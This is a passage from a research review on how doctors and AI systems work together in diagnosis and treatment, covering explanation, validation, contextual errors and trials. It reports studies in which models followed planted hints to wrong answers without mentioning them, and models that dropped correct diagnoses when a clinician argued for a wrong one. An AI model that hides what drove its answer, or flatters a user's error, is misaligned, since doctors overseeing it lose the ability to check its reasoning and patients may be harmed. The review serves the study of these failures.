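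*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. On 100 exam questions, removing the evidence for a single reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

These figures probably make the models look less faithful than they are. Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough, crackling sounds in the chest and a shadow on the X-ray. A doctor might use all four to diagnose pneumonia, yet she would make the same diagnosis with any three. Exam questions often contain several clues to the same answer too. This may also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that correct answers depended less on the listed concepts than wrong ones did (21.2% against 39.8%), since losing one clue is less likely to change a well-supported answer. Both teams acknowledge limits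 to the method, and Afolabi and colleagues describe their figure as a lower bound.

Afolabi and colleagues found more convincing evidence by adding a hint to each question, a line stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, but ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. A doctor reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer, with no sign of where the answer came from.

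Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning is false, because any short text has to omit most of a model's calculations. When they allowed models more computation for their answers, the models mentioned hints more often, as much as 90% of the time in some settings. Afolabi and colleagues limited the length of the reasoning, so the objection might apply to their study. But Claude, the only model with a strict limit on its whole reply, mentioned the hint most often.

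The distinction hardly matters to a doctor, because she can't discount a hint that the explanation leaves out, whether the cause is false reasoning or lack of space.

An explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful to the model's reasoning. If it mentions a cavity in the upper right lung, a radiologist can look for one, and if she finds none, she has good reason to reject the diagnosis. She is checking claims about the patient, not how the model reached its answer. But the diagnosis can be wrong even when every statement in the explanation is true. The sources that persuaded doctors to abandon right answers may also have been accurate.

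### Should hospitals explain, simplify or test?

Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* that developers should build readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She says a post-hoc explanation must be wrong for some cases, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly could replace it. She also denies that black boxes are generally more accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age and blood pressure.

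Holzinger replies that following this advice would mean giving up the methods that currently perform best. That objection is fair for medical images but weak for tables of clinical measurements, since the readable pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built was no less accurate than random forests. A hospital choosing a risk score based on such measurements should ask for a readable one, unless the supplier can show that it would be less accurate. The trials above don't show whether doctors would catch a readable model's errors at the bedside, because none of them gave doctors such a model to check.

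Others think medicine should worry less about explanations of any kind. Alex London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still don't fully understand lithium. Doctors use these drugs because studies showed that the drugs help. Plausible theories about how a treatment works have often turned out to be wrong, so London would rather have good evidence that a model is accurate and reliable for a particular use than an explanation of how it works. Ghassemi and colleagues agree that careful validation is a better safeguard than explanations of individual decisions, which they think current methods cannot provide reliably.

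One reply is that validation gives only an average. Knowing that a model is right for 90% of patients doesn't tell a pathologist whether to trust it about the slide in front of her. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* says explanations are most needed when the expert and the machine disagree. The need is real, but the trials give little reason to think that current explanations meet it.

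The asthma rule supports a better reply, because testing the model on the hospitals' own records would not have revealed the problem. London could answer that the hospitals should have validated the model for its intended use by running a trial in which it guided admissions. Such a trial might well have exposed the problem, but only after some patients with asthma had been sent home, whereas reading the rule exposed it before anyone was at risk.

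In that case, researchers and doctors examined a model together, with plenty of time, before any hospital used it. Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use of explanations, to help developers and auditors find faults. But they reject the expectation that a busy clinician can use an explanation to decide whether the model is right about the next patient.

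## What does the doctor know about the patient that the model does not?

A doctor who cannot tell how a model reached its answer may still know something about the patient that makes the answer wrong. She can see that he is paler than last week, hear from his daughter that he has stopped taking his tablets, or order another test. However well engineers train the model, it cannot use facts that are missing from its input. This argument from context is a direct reason for doctors to review individual decisions.

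*One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "contextual errors" for outputs that look appropriate given the medical record but are wrong because some context is missing or the model has misinterpreted it.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and field to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. If his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stick to the prediction, however good the formula is. A broken leg is too rare for the formula to include, but it is easy to verify and almost enough on its own to rule out the trip.

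Meehl's book reviewed studies that compared formulas with clinicians' predictions, and the formulas usually did at least as well. In a 1989 article with Robyn Dawes and David Faust, he warned that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions, and so make more wrong changes than right ones.

Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer for 900 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of its 100 errors involve something as decisive as a broken leg. A doctor who reverses only those 20 answers cuts the errors to 80. But suppose she also reverses the answers for 60 other patients she thinks are exceptions, and picks them no better than chance. The formula is right about roughly 55 of them, so she corrects 5 errors and introduces 55 new ones. That brings the total to 130, which is 30 more than if she had followed the formula every time.

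A doctor will do better than the model only if she knows something relevant that it lacks, or makes better use of the information they share. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, argue that population statistics cannot give the certainty that a decision about one person often requires, and that clinical judgment has to make up for this. But a doctor's judgment is also based on earlier patients, and she cannot be certain either.

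### Errors of context in real records

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, could check patients' medicines for safety problems. The model received each patient's coded history of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, but no free-text notes. A clinician graded its output for 277 patients. The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who did not. But its output was completely correct, including the proposed remedy, for only 46.9% of patients.

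Normand and colleagues counted 178 separate failures. Only 25 were factual mistakes, such as getting the ingredients of a heart drug wrong. They classed the other 153 (86%) as failures of contextual reasoning. Most would have caused at most mild harm if someone had followed the advice. The clinician could see the model's output while grading it, which probably made the grades more generous. Newer models may do better.

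The clinician worked from the same coded record as the model and so had no extra facts about these patients. Many of the errors came from misjudging what the record implied or failing to notice what it left out. A model could in principle learn to avoid both mistakes, but how likely that is depends on what kind of context is missing.

The doctor may know facts about the patient that the model lacks. For one patient with high blood pressure readings at the clinic, the model recommended a drug without first confirming the diagnosis with the home measurements that British guidelines advise. More data would solve this. If the missing fact is in another hospital's files, linking the records is enough. If only the patient knows it, someone must ask, and if nobody knows it yet, someone must examine or test the patient. *MedBeads* (2026), a proposal for organising records so that language models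 get complete information, points out that a model may produce a coherent answer from a partial record. Readers then have trouble telling what came from the record and what the model filled in.

The model can also lack local context. For 30 patients, it was wrong about how British healthcare works. One woman had prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The model treated the second as a duplicate and recommended stopping it, but her doctor wanted her to take 3.75 mg, and no single tablet contains that dose. A pharmacist in Liverpool would know this, and engineers could add it to the model's instructions in one sentence.

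A change of hospital can also make a model less useful even if it works as before. The pneumonia model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity was right about one flagged patient in three when 10% of patients had pneumonia. In a clinic where only 2% have it, the model would correctly flag 18 patients in 1,000 and wrongly flag 196, so one flag in 12 would be right. Patients and equipment may differ too. Toma and Yusupov cite a systematic review in which most radiology algorithms did at least somewhat worse on outside data. They also describe classifiers that failed on X-rays of children's wrists, where the growth plates make the bones look different from an adult's.

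More data can largely solve this problem. A hospital can test the model on its own patients, adjust the threshold and retrain the model if necessary. A local doctor may be the first to suspect that the model is unreliable there, since she knows that the clinic sees mostly children or that the scanner is new. But she usually doesn't know which patients the model was trained on, so she can't work out from one case how far to discount its answer.

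A patient's values and wishes are the hardest information to give the model. An 80-year-old woman in the NHS study had heart disease, kidney disease and documented frailty, and had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart medicines nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. That might have been good advice for a younger patient, but for someone so frail, comfort may matter more than preventing a heart attack in ten years. A note of her goals would have helped, but the coded records contained none.

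Other patients' records can show how much a statin would reduce a woman's risk, but not whether she wants to take it. Two people with identical records may reasonably make different choices, and either may choose differently next year. Without asking her, a doctor can only guess what she wants, and a machine could also do the asking.

### What patient history added for radiologists

Radiologists often work without meeting the patient, but they usually receive some history along with the image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured the value of that history. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. Each radiologist read X-rays alone, with the patient's history, with an AI prediction, and with both the history and the prediction. The history consisted of the referring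 doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a network called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

The radiologists estimated the probability that each abnormality was present. Agarwal and colleagues compared these estimates with a reference diagnosis, based on the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had both the image and the history. Having the history brought the participants' estimates 4.0% closer to the reference. Seeing the AI's predictions did not significantly improve their estimates on average, although the AI alone, with an AUC of 0.85, was more accurate than 78% of the participants.

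Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that an ideal decision-maker using both the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own judgment could reach an AUC of 0.88. So the radiologists knew something that the AI did not, even though most were less accurate.

A 4% improvement is modest, and it may overstate the benefit of the history, since the panel that set the reference had read it too. Notes and laboratory results are text and numbers, which newer models can take as input. CheXpert lacked them largely because privacy rules make such data hard to assemble for training. The experiment therefore shows the value of information in the record but cannot show the value of seeing the patient, because none of the participants did.

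### Why the combination fell short

To find out how the radiologists used the AI's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues compared their estimates for the same X-rays with and without them. They fitted a formula that uses odds, the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(the radiologist's own odds)

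The strength of a piece of evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. Someone who weighs all the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists had *b* = 0.26 for the AI's evidence and *d* = 0.88 for their own, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight in comparison.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction is independent evidence that should multiply the odds by 8. The odds should become 2 to 1, or 67%. With the weights from the experiment, she reaches only 34%. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. These results are averages, and individual radiologists varied a good deal.

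Automation neglect would waste much of the AI's help, but it can't explain why some predictions made radiologists less accurate. They improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, and got worse when it gave an intermediate one. They probably got worse because they also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

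Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow on an image estimates a 40% chance of it. The AI, responding to the same shadow, outputs 30%. Because she has already counted the shadow, an output of only 30% may be a reason to lower her estimate. If she treats the output as independent of her own reading, she will raise her estimate instead, because 30% is above the 10% average. The researchers calculated that treating the two as independent pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments, and in those cases the AI's predictions made the radiologists less accurate.

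Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. This is a problem for the argument from context, which depends on doctors adding what they know to what the model has found. These radiologists had useful knowledge but combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

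### When doctors tell a model what they think

A doctor using a language model can type what she knows into the prompt. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using 21 versions of eight models. Each model first received only the case description and listed possible diagnoses and next steps. It then received the same description with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

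The models included the right diagnosis more often when the reasoning came from an expert, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain was probably copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. When the clinician's list omitted the right diagnosis, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 points. The older GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

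The misleading version also recommended harmful next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. Expert raters considered some of these steps potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of those in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 25.9% for GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting and 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on its highest setting.

Models that resisted bad advice from clinicians sometimes resisted good advice too. GPT-4o always gave up a wrong diagnosis when a clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length gave up right diagnoses only 6–7% of the time, but they corrected wrong ones only 26–28% of the time.

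The models already had the facts of each case, so the clinicians were adding opinions rather than new facts. This suggests giving the model every relevant observation but withholding the suspected diagnosis until it has answered. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's view first when it tends to agree with the user. Otherwise a doctor may mistake her own opinion, repeated by the model, for an independent one and count the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

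Opening the clinician's message with a statement of uncertainty also helped. In three newer models, it recovered the diagnoses lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

### Models that read, listen and ask

Models now receive much more context than CheXpert did. They can read years of records, along with software-generated transcripts of consultations. But a transcript leaves out a limp or the smell of alcohol unless someone mentions it. Some of the information in a long record is also out of date, and the NHS model sometimes acted on old information without checking whether it still applied.

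A model that can ask questions has a better chance of finding the missing fact. Normand and colleagues cite a study in which AMIE, an experimental medical chatbot from Google, did better than primary care physicians on 30 of 32 measures in simulated interviews. But *Doctor-R1* (2025) reports that the most common failure of a model trained to question patients was leaving out a necessary question. It might not ask about current medicines or allergies, or check for signs of an emergency.

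A model also has to recognise when it has too little information. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 50 medical conversations with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A safe reply would express uncertainty or ask for the missing details. Three doctors, one of them Afrasyab, rated a sample of 50 replies and judged 46% too confident by majority vote. AI judges flagged only 24% of the same replies. The sample is small, and some of the shortened messages could still be answered safely. However, most of the cuts fell in the middle of a word, an obvious clue that something was missing, and a model would get no such clue from a patient who forgets to mention a blood thinner.

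*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested models on questions from patients who were following a prescribed procedure. Although the models were instructed not to assume anything about the patient's condition beyond what they had been told, each made errors on 36% to 59% of the questions. Giving them more background cleared up some uncertainty about the procedure, but it did not show how the patient was doing, and it led to new unsupported assumptions.

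For now, a doctor who has just examined the patient often has an advantage over the model, but one who approves its outputs from an office, using the same record, lacks most of that advantage unless she phones to find out more.

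## Do doctors working with AI decide better, and do they catch its mistakes?

A doctor can correct a model's mistake only if she gets that case right. The value of her review therefore depends on which cases she and the model each get wrong, as well as how many.

### When doctor and model make the same mistakes

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 patients and gets 80 wrong. A doctor who reads the same cases without seeing the model's answers gets 100 wrong, or 10%. If her errors are unrelated to the model's, she will miss 10% of the model's 80 errors, or 8. But some patients may be hard for anyone to diagnose. If that makes her miss half of the model's errors, she will miss 40, even though she and the model are each as accurate overall as before.

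| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 8 | 40 |
| Only the model wrong | 72 | 40 |
| Only the doctor wrong | 92 | 60 |
| Both right | 828 | 860 |

When the doctor and the model are both wrong about a yes-or-no question, they agree, so nothing prompts a second look. When they disagree, one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. A doctor who always kept her own answer would make 100 errors, 20 more than the model alone. To get down to 8 or 40 errors, she would have to pick the right answer in every disagreement.

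*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that hospitals count these four groups in their own cases before they install a language model. The paper cites mixed evidence on whether doctors and AI make the same mistakes. Zöller and colleagues found that, on the same 2,133 written cases, physicians' errors differed from language models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. In breast screening, though, the lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI.

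Software engineers once hoped that independently written programs would fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program through a million tests each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, as you would expect if some inputs are harder than others.

As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has published the four counts for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. An audit to collect them would have to be large. In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, with error rates close to those above, a hospital wants to be confident that shared errors are no more than 1.2 times what chance would produce. A doctor and model whose errors were unrelated would pass this test in only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000. So most of the evidence on doctors and AI comes from trials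 that compare overall scores.

### Doctors, models and both together on written cases

In an early randomised trial, access to GPT-4 did not clearly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored these answers without knowing which group they came from. Over 244 completed cases, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

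GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but this was based on only three runs through the cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined. The confidence interval for its lead over unaided doctors ran from 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues warn that the result does not support diagnosis without physician oversight, because clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case.

One possible explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use a chatbot well. The trial *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) tested a version of GPT-4 customised to give its own assessment, compare it with the doctor's and comment on where they differed. Seventy American physicians completed 254 assessments of the same six cases. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first and then revised scored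 82%, up from 75% for their initial answers, written without AI. The AI alone scored 87% in the detailed results (90% in the abstract), which was not significantly better than doctors using it.

Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. However, that opinion was not fully independent, because the AI often failed to follow the researchers' instruction to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. Amoei and colleagues report that, in a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included every one of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but 3% of the time when it answered first.

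GPT-4 was more useful for deciding what to do next. In a later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 92 physicians to work through five cases with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to it raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. But doctors using GPT-4 did not do clearly better than GPT-4 alone, as Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium*.

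Newer AI systems have raised doctors' scores by more than earlier ones did, and the systems score higher still on their own. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of difficult kidney cases with AI and 37.2% without, while GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1%. The AI rarely led clinicians to abandon a right answer. The unaided group had no references to consult in place of the AI, which probably made the AI look more helpful than it would be in practice.

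*An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,250 treatment plans written by 250 physicians at 98 institutions. Each physician wrote three plans unaided, three with a search tool and three with an AI system that used the same medical knowledge base. The plans scored an average of 53.4, 61.1 and 66.3 out of 100, respectively, so more than half of the improvement could have come from good reference material. The AI system's own plans scored 19.1 points higher than those of the doctors using it. The team that built the system also ran the study, although a panel of senior specialists wrote the scoring standards without seeing the system's output.

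| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Nephrology trial, diagnosis | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, lung cancer plans | 53.4 | 66.3 | about 85 |

All of these are test scores, and no patient's treatment depended on them.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used questions closer to everyday practice. Its 100 cases came from electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. An updated version includes a randomised study from April 2026, in which 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases. They used ordinary references for two cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for two, and any tool they liked for two. An automatic grader compared the 606 plans with lists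 of actions that specialists had rated. Plans gained points for appropriate actions and lost them for omissions and harmful suggestions, with severe errors counting most.

Doctors who could use AI scored higher than they did with ordinary references, but still lower than leading models working alone. One reason, based on the chat transcripts, is that GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctors left out of their plans. Plans that combined all of its suggestions with the doctors' own ideas would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice. So the doctors and the model had different weaknesses, but the doctors made little use of this. Those who consulted the AI sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case.

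The scoring may exaggerate how much the doctors missed. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grader often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors may well provide in person without writing down for a researcher.

Other fields show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, many of them outside medicine. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to do better than both when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was more accurate. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something,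 such as a text, than for decisions.

Research on clinicians using language models is producing similar results. Bokov and colleagues describe meta-analyses from 2026 in which clinicians with AI outperformed clinicians without it on average, though the effects varied widely and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished. According to Amoei and colleagues, one of these meta-analyses, by G. Wang and colleagues, found that clinicians and AI working together did not reliably outperform whichever of the two was better alone.

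### Trials with real patients

Higher test scores may not make patients healthier. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial of 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most patients. They randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a tool built on GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The tool read each officer's notes during the consultation and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice.

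The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial could have detected a halving of treatment failures, but it could not establish whether the tool has a modest benefit or none.

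The AI did improve the officers' notes. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate (odds ratios of about 1.7). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of an almost identical tool in the same network of clinics, estimated that the tool would prevent a wrong diagnosis in about 22,000 visits a year and a treatment error in about 29,000. Every clinician surveyed said the tool improved their care. Many of the errors may make no difference to patients within two weeks, since only about 2% had a treatment failure even without the tool.

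In the Kenyan trial, a panel of family doctors also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decision unjustified 72% of the time. Because most of the advice was good, the officers' main mistake was probably using it too little.

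*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied the use of a language model at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. There, 21 community health workers wrote care plans for 660 patients, read the model's feedback and revised the plans if they wished. A physician then examined and treated each patient. For 491 of the visits, the physician was also due to judge the original and revised plans in random order, without being told which was which.

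The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the AI had helped them give better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and in nearly as many of the revised ones.

Part of the trouble was that the AI's recommendations were about as likely to move a worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The AI made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Abaluck and colleagues conclude that the human in the loop did not filter out the less helpful advice.

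They also asked academic doctors to review the written plans for 59 of the patients. These reviewers found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could easily be chance. Abaluck and colleagues point out that the academic doctors may have been better judges of long-term risks such as high blood pressure. Even so, the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about every trial that scores written plans.

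Neither of these trials tested doctors, who may be better at telling good advice from bad. Doctors do seem to benefit when the AI has a narrow task whose result is easy to check. *Augmentation or erosion* reports two randomised trials of software that points out possible growths to the doctor during a colonoscopy. With the software, the share of patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial with 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one with 1,058. Neither trial measured cancers or deaths. A doctor can look more closely at a flagged spot within seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis may take days of tests.

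### When the AI is wrong

Average scores in trials can hide what happens when the AI makes a mistake. To study automation bias, researchers plant errors and count how often doctors accept them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

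Training doctors to use AI has not solved the problem either. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2026) in which physicians had 20 hours of teaching on AI, but those who got incorrect advice from a language model still lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy. Wrong advice also misled clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, and radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial, especially when it came as a list of diagnoses.

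A doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have made the same mistake without it, so agreement alone does not show automation bias. To tell the difference, researchers can record what the AI would have suggested to doctors who did not see its output, and count how often those doctors reach the same wrong diagnosis on their own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a trial of this kind, in which physicians interview simulated patients by voice. The trial's designers expected the AI to raise physicians' overall accuracy but also to make them more likely to make the same errors as the AI.

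Both effects can occur at once, so the overall result depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's suggestion was wrong for 30% of the test mammograms. A model that errs in 3% of cases would mislead radiologists far less often. But a doctor who has seen a hundred correct answers in a row has less reason to check the next one, and so may be more likely to miss an error when it does occur.

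Doctors also miss errors in text that AI writes for them to send. Many health systems now use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor is supposed to correct each draft. *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) tested 20 primary care physicians on a simulated inbox with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and they sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small, and doctors may read more carefully when a real patient is waiting, though they may also have less time.

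Reviewing a draft can still improve it. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* reports how thirty healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85% of the ratings were 4 or higher when a physician had revised an AI draft, compared with 65% for physicians writing alone and 53% for the AI alone. This is one of the few comparisons in which physicians and AI together did better than either alone, and it fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people and AI work together better when creating things than when making decisions. The study took place at only one hospital, and because it measured the overall impression a text made, it can't show how many errors the physicians caught.

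### Losing the skill to check

A doctor who reviews AI's work needs to be able to do the task without it, and regular use may weaken that ability. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports the best-known evidence of such deskilling, from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. After the centres introduced AI, their doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. They found an adenoma in 22.4% of those patients, down from 28.4% before the centres had AI.

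The study compared two periods and was not a randomised trial. If doctors switched the AI on for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period. The study followed them for only a few months, so it can't show whether the loss would grow, level off or disappear with practice.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out what a better test would measure. Their "skilling effect" is the difference between two results at the same point in time:

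skilling effect = (result without AI, after using it for every earlier decision) − (result without AI, having never used it)

A negative number means the doctor has lost some skill by using the AI. The Polish study measured something close to the first result, but compared it with earlier results at the same centres. If the rate at similar centres without AI had dropped from 28% to 25% over the same months because their doctors were overworked, the AI would account for only about half of the study's six-point fall. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring the effect properly by randomly assigning some doctors to use AI throughout, some to go without, and others to start or stop at different times.

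Few researchers have looked for such changes. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, most of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the tool. *Augmentation or erosion*, which searched the literature up to August 2026, still bases its account of lost skill on the one Polish study.

Even if the six-point loss is real, patients may be better off with the AI, because detection rose by 9 and 14 points in the two randomised trials while the software was running. The loss would hurt patients when the software was switched off, or when the doctor had to notice something it had missed. Toma and Yusupov also argue, but do not show, that automating routine cases would leave doctors with only the hardest ones and erode their expertise. This is plausible, since people learn to recognise what is unusual by seeing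 many normal cases.

### Does review spoil good answers?

Some people conclude from these trials that a doctor's review mostly adds noise to the output of a better decision-maker. Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose a model is right in a share *p* of cases. The reviewing doctor corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers, but also overturns a share *s* of its right ones. Her review reduces the number of errors only if

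*c* × (1 − *p*) > *s* × *p*

The model in the opening example was right 92% of the time, so to improve on its accuracy, the doctor must be more than 11.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one (0.92/0.08). If she corrects half of its errors, she can overturn at most 4.3% of its right answers without lowering accuracy. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the ratio rises to 99 and the limit falls to 0.5%. A doctor who overrides both models at the same rates can therefore improve on the less accurate one and make the more accurate one's results worse.

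The trials suggest that few reviewers can judge advice that well. The Nigerian health workers barely did better than chance at choosing between good and bad advice, and the American generalists left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions. On this view, the case for review gets weaker with every new model. A hospital that wants a second check could even use another model. Wu and colleagues found that a model scored 2.6 points higher when it reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own, though a weak final reviewer could make the result worse.

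However, the arithmetic counts every error equally. A doctor who prevents one death and orders nine unnecessary blood tests has increased the number of errors, but most patients would want her to keep reviewing. A doctor may also be a more useful second reader than her own score suggests. If Zöller and colleagues are right that a model's errors are more like another model's than like a physician's, she will notice some mistakes that a second model would repeat.

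### What the tests leave out

Defenders of review reply that the trials put inexperienced users in front of written cases, and so miss most of what doctors contribute.

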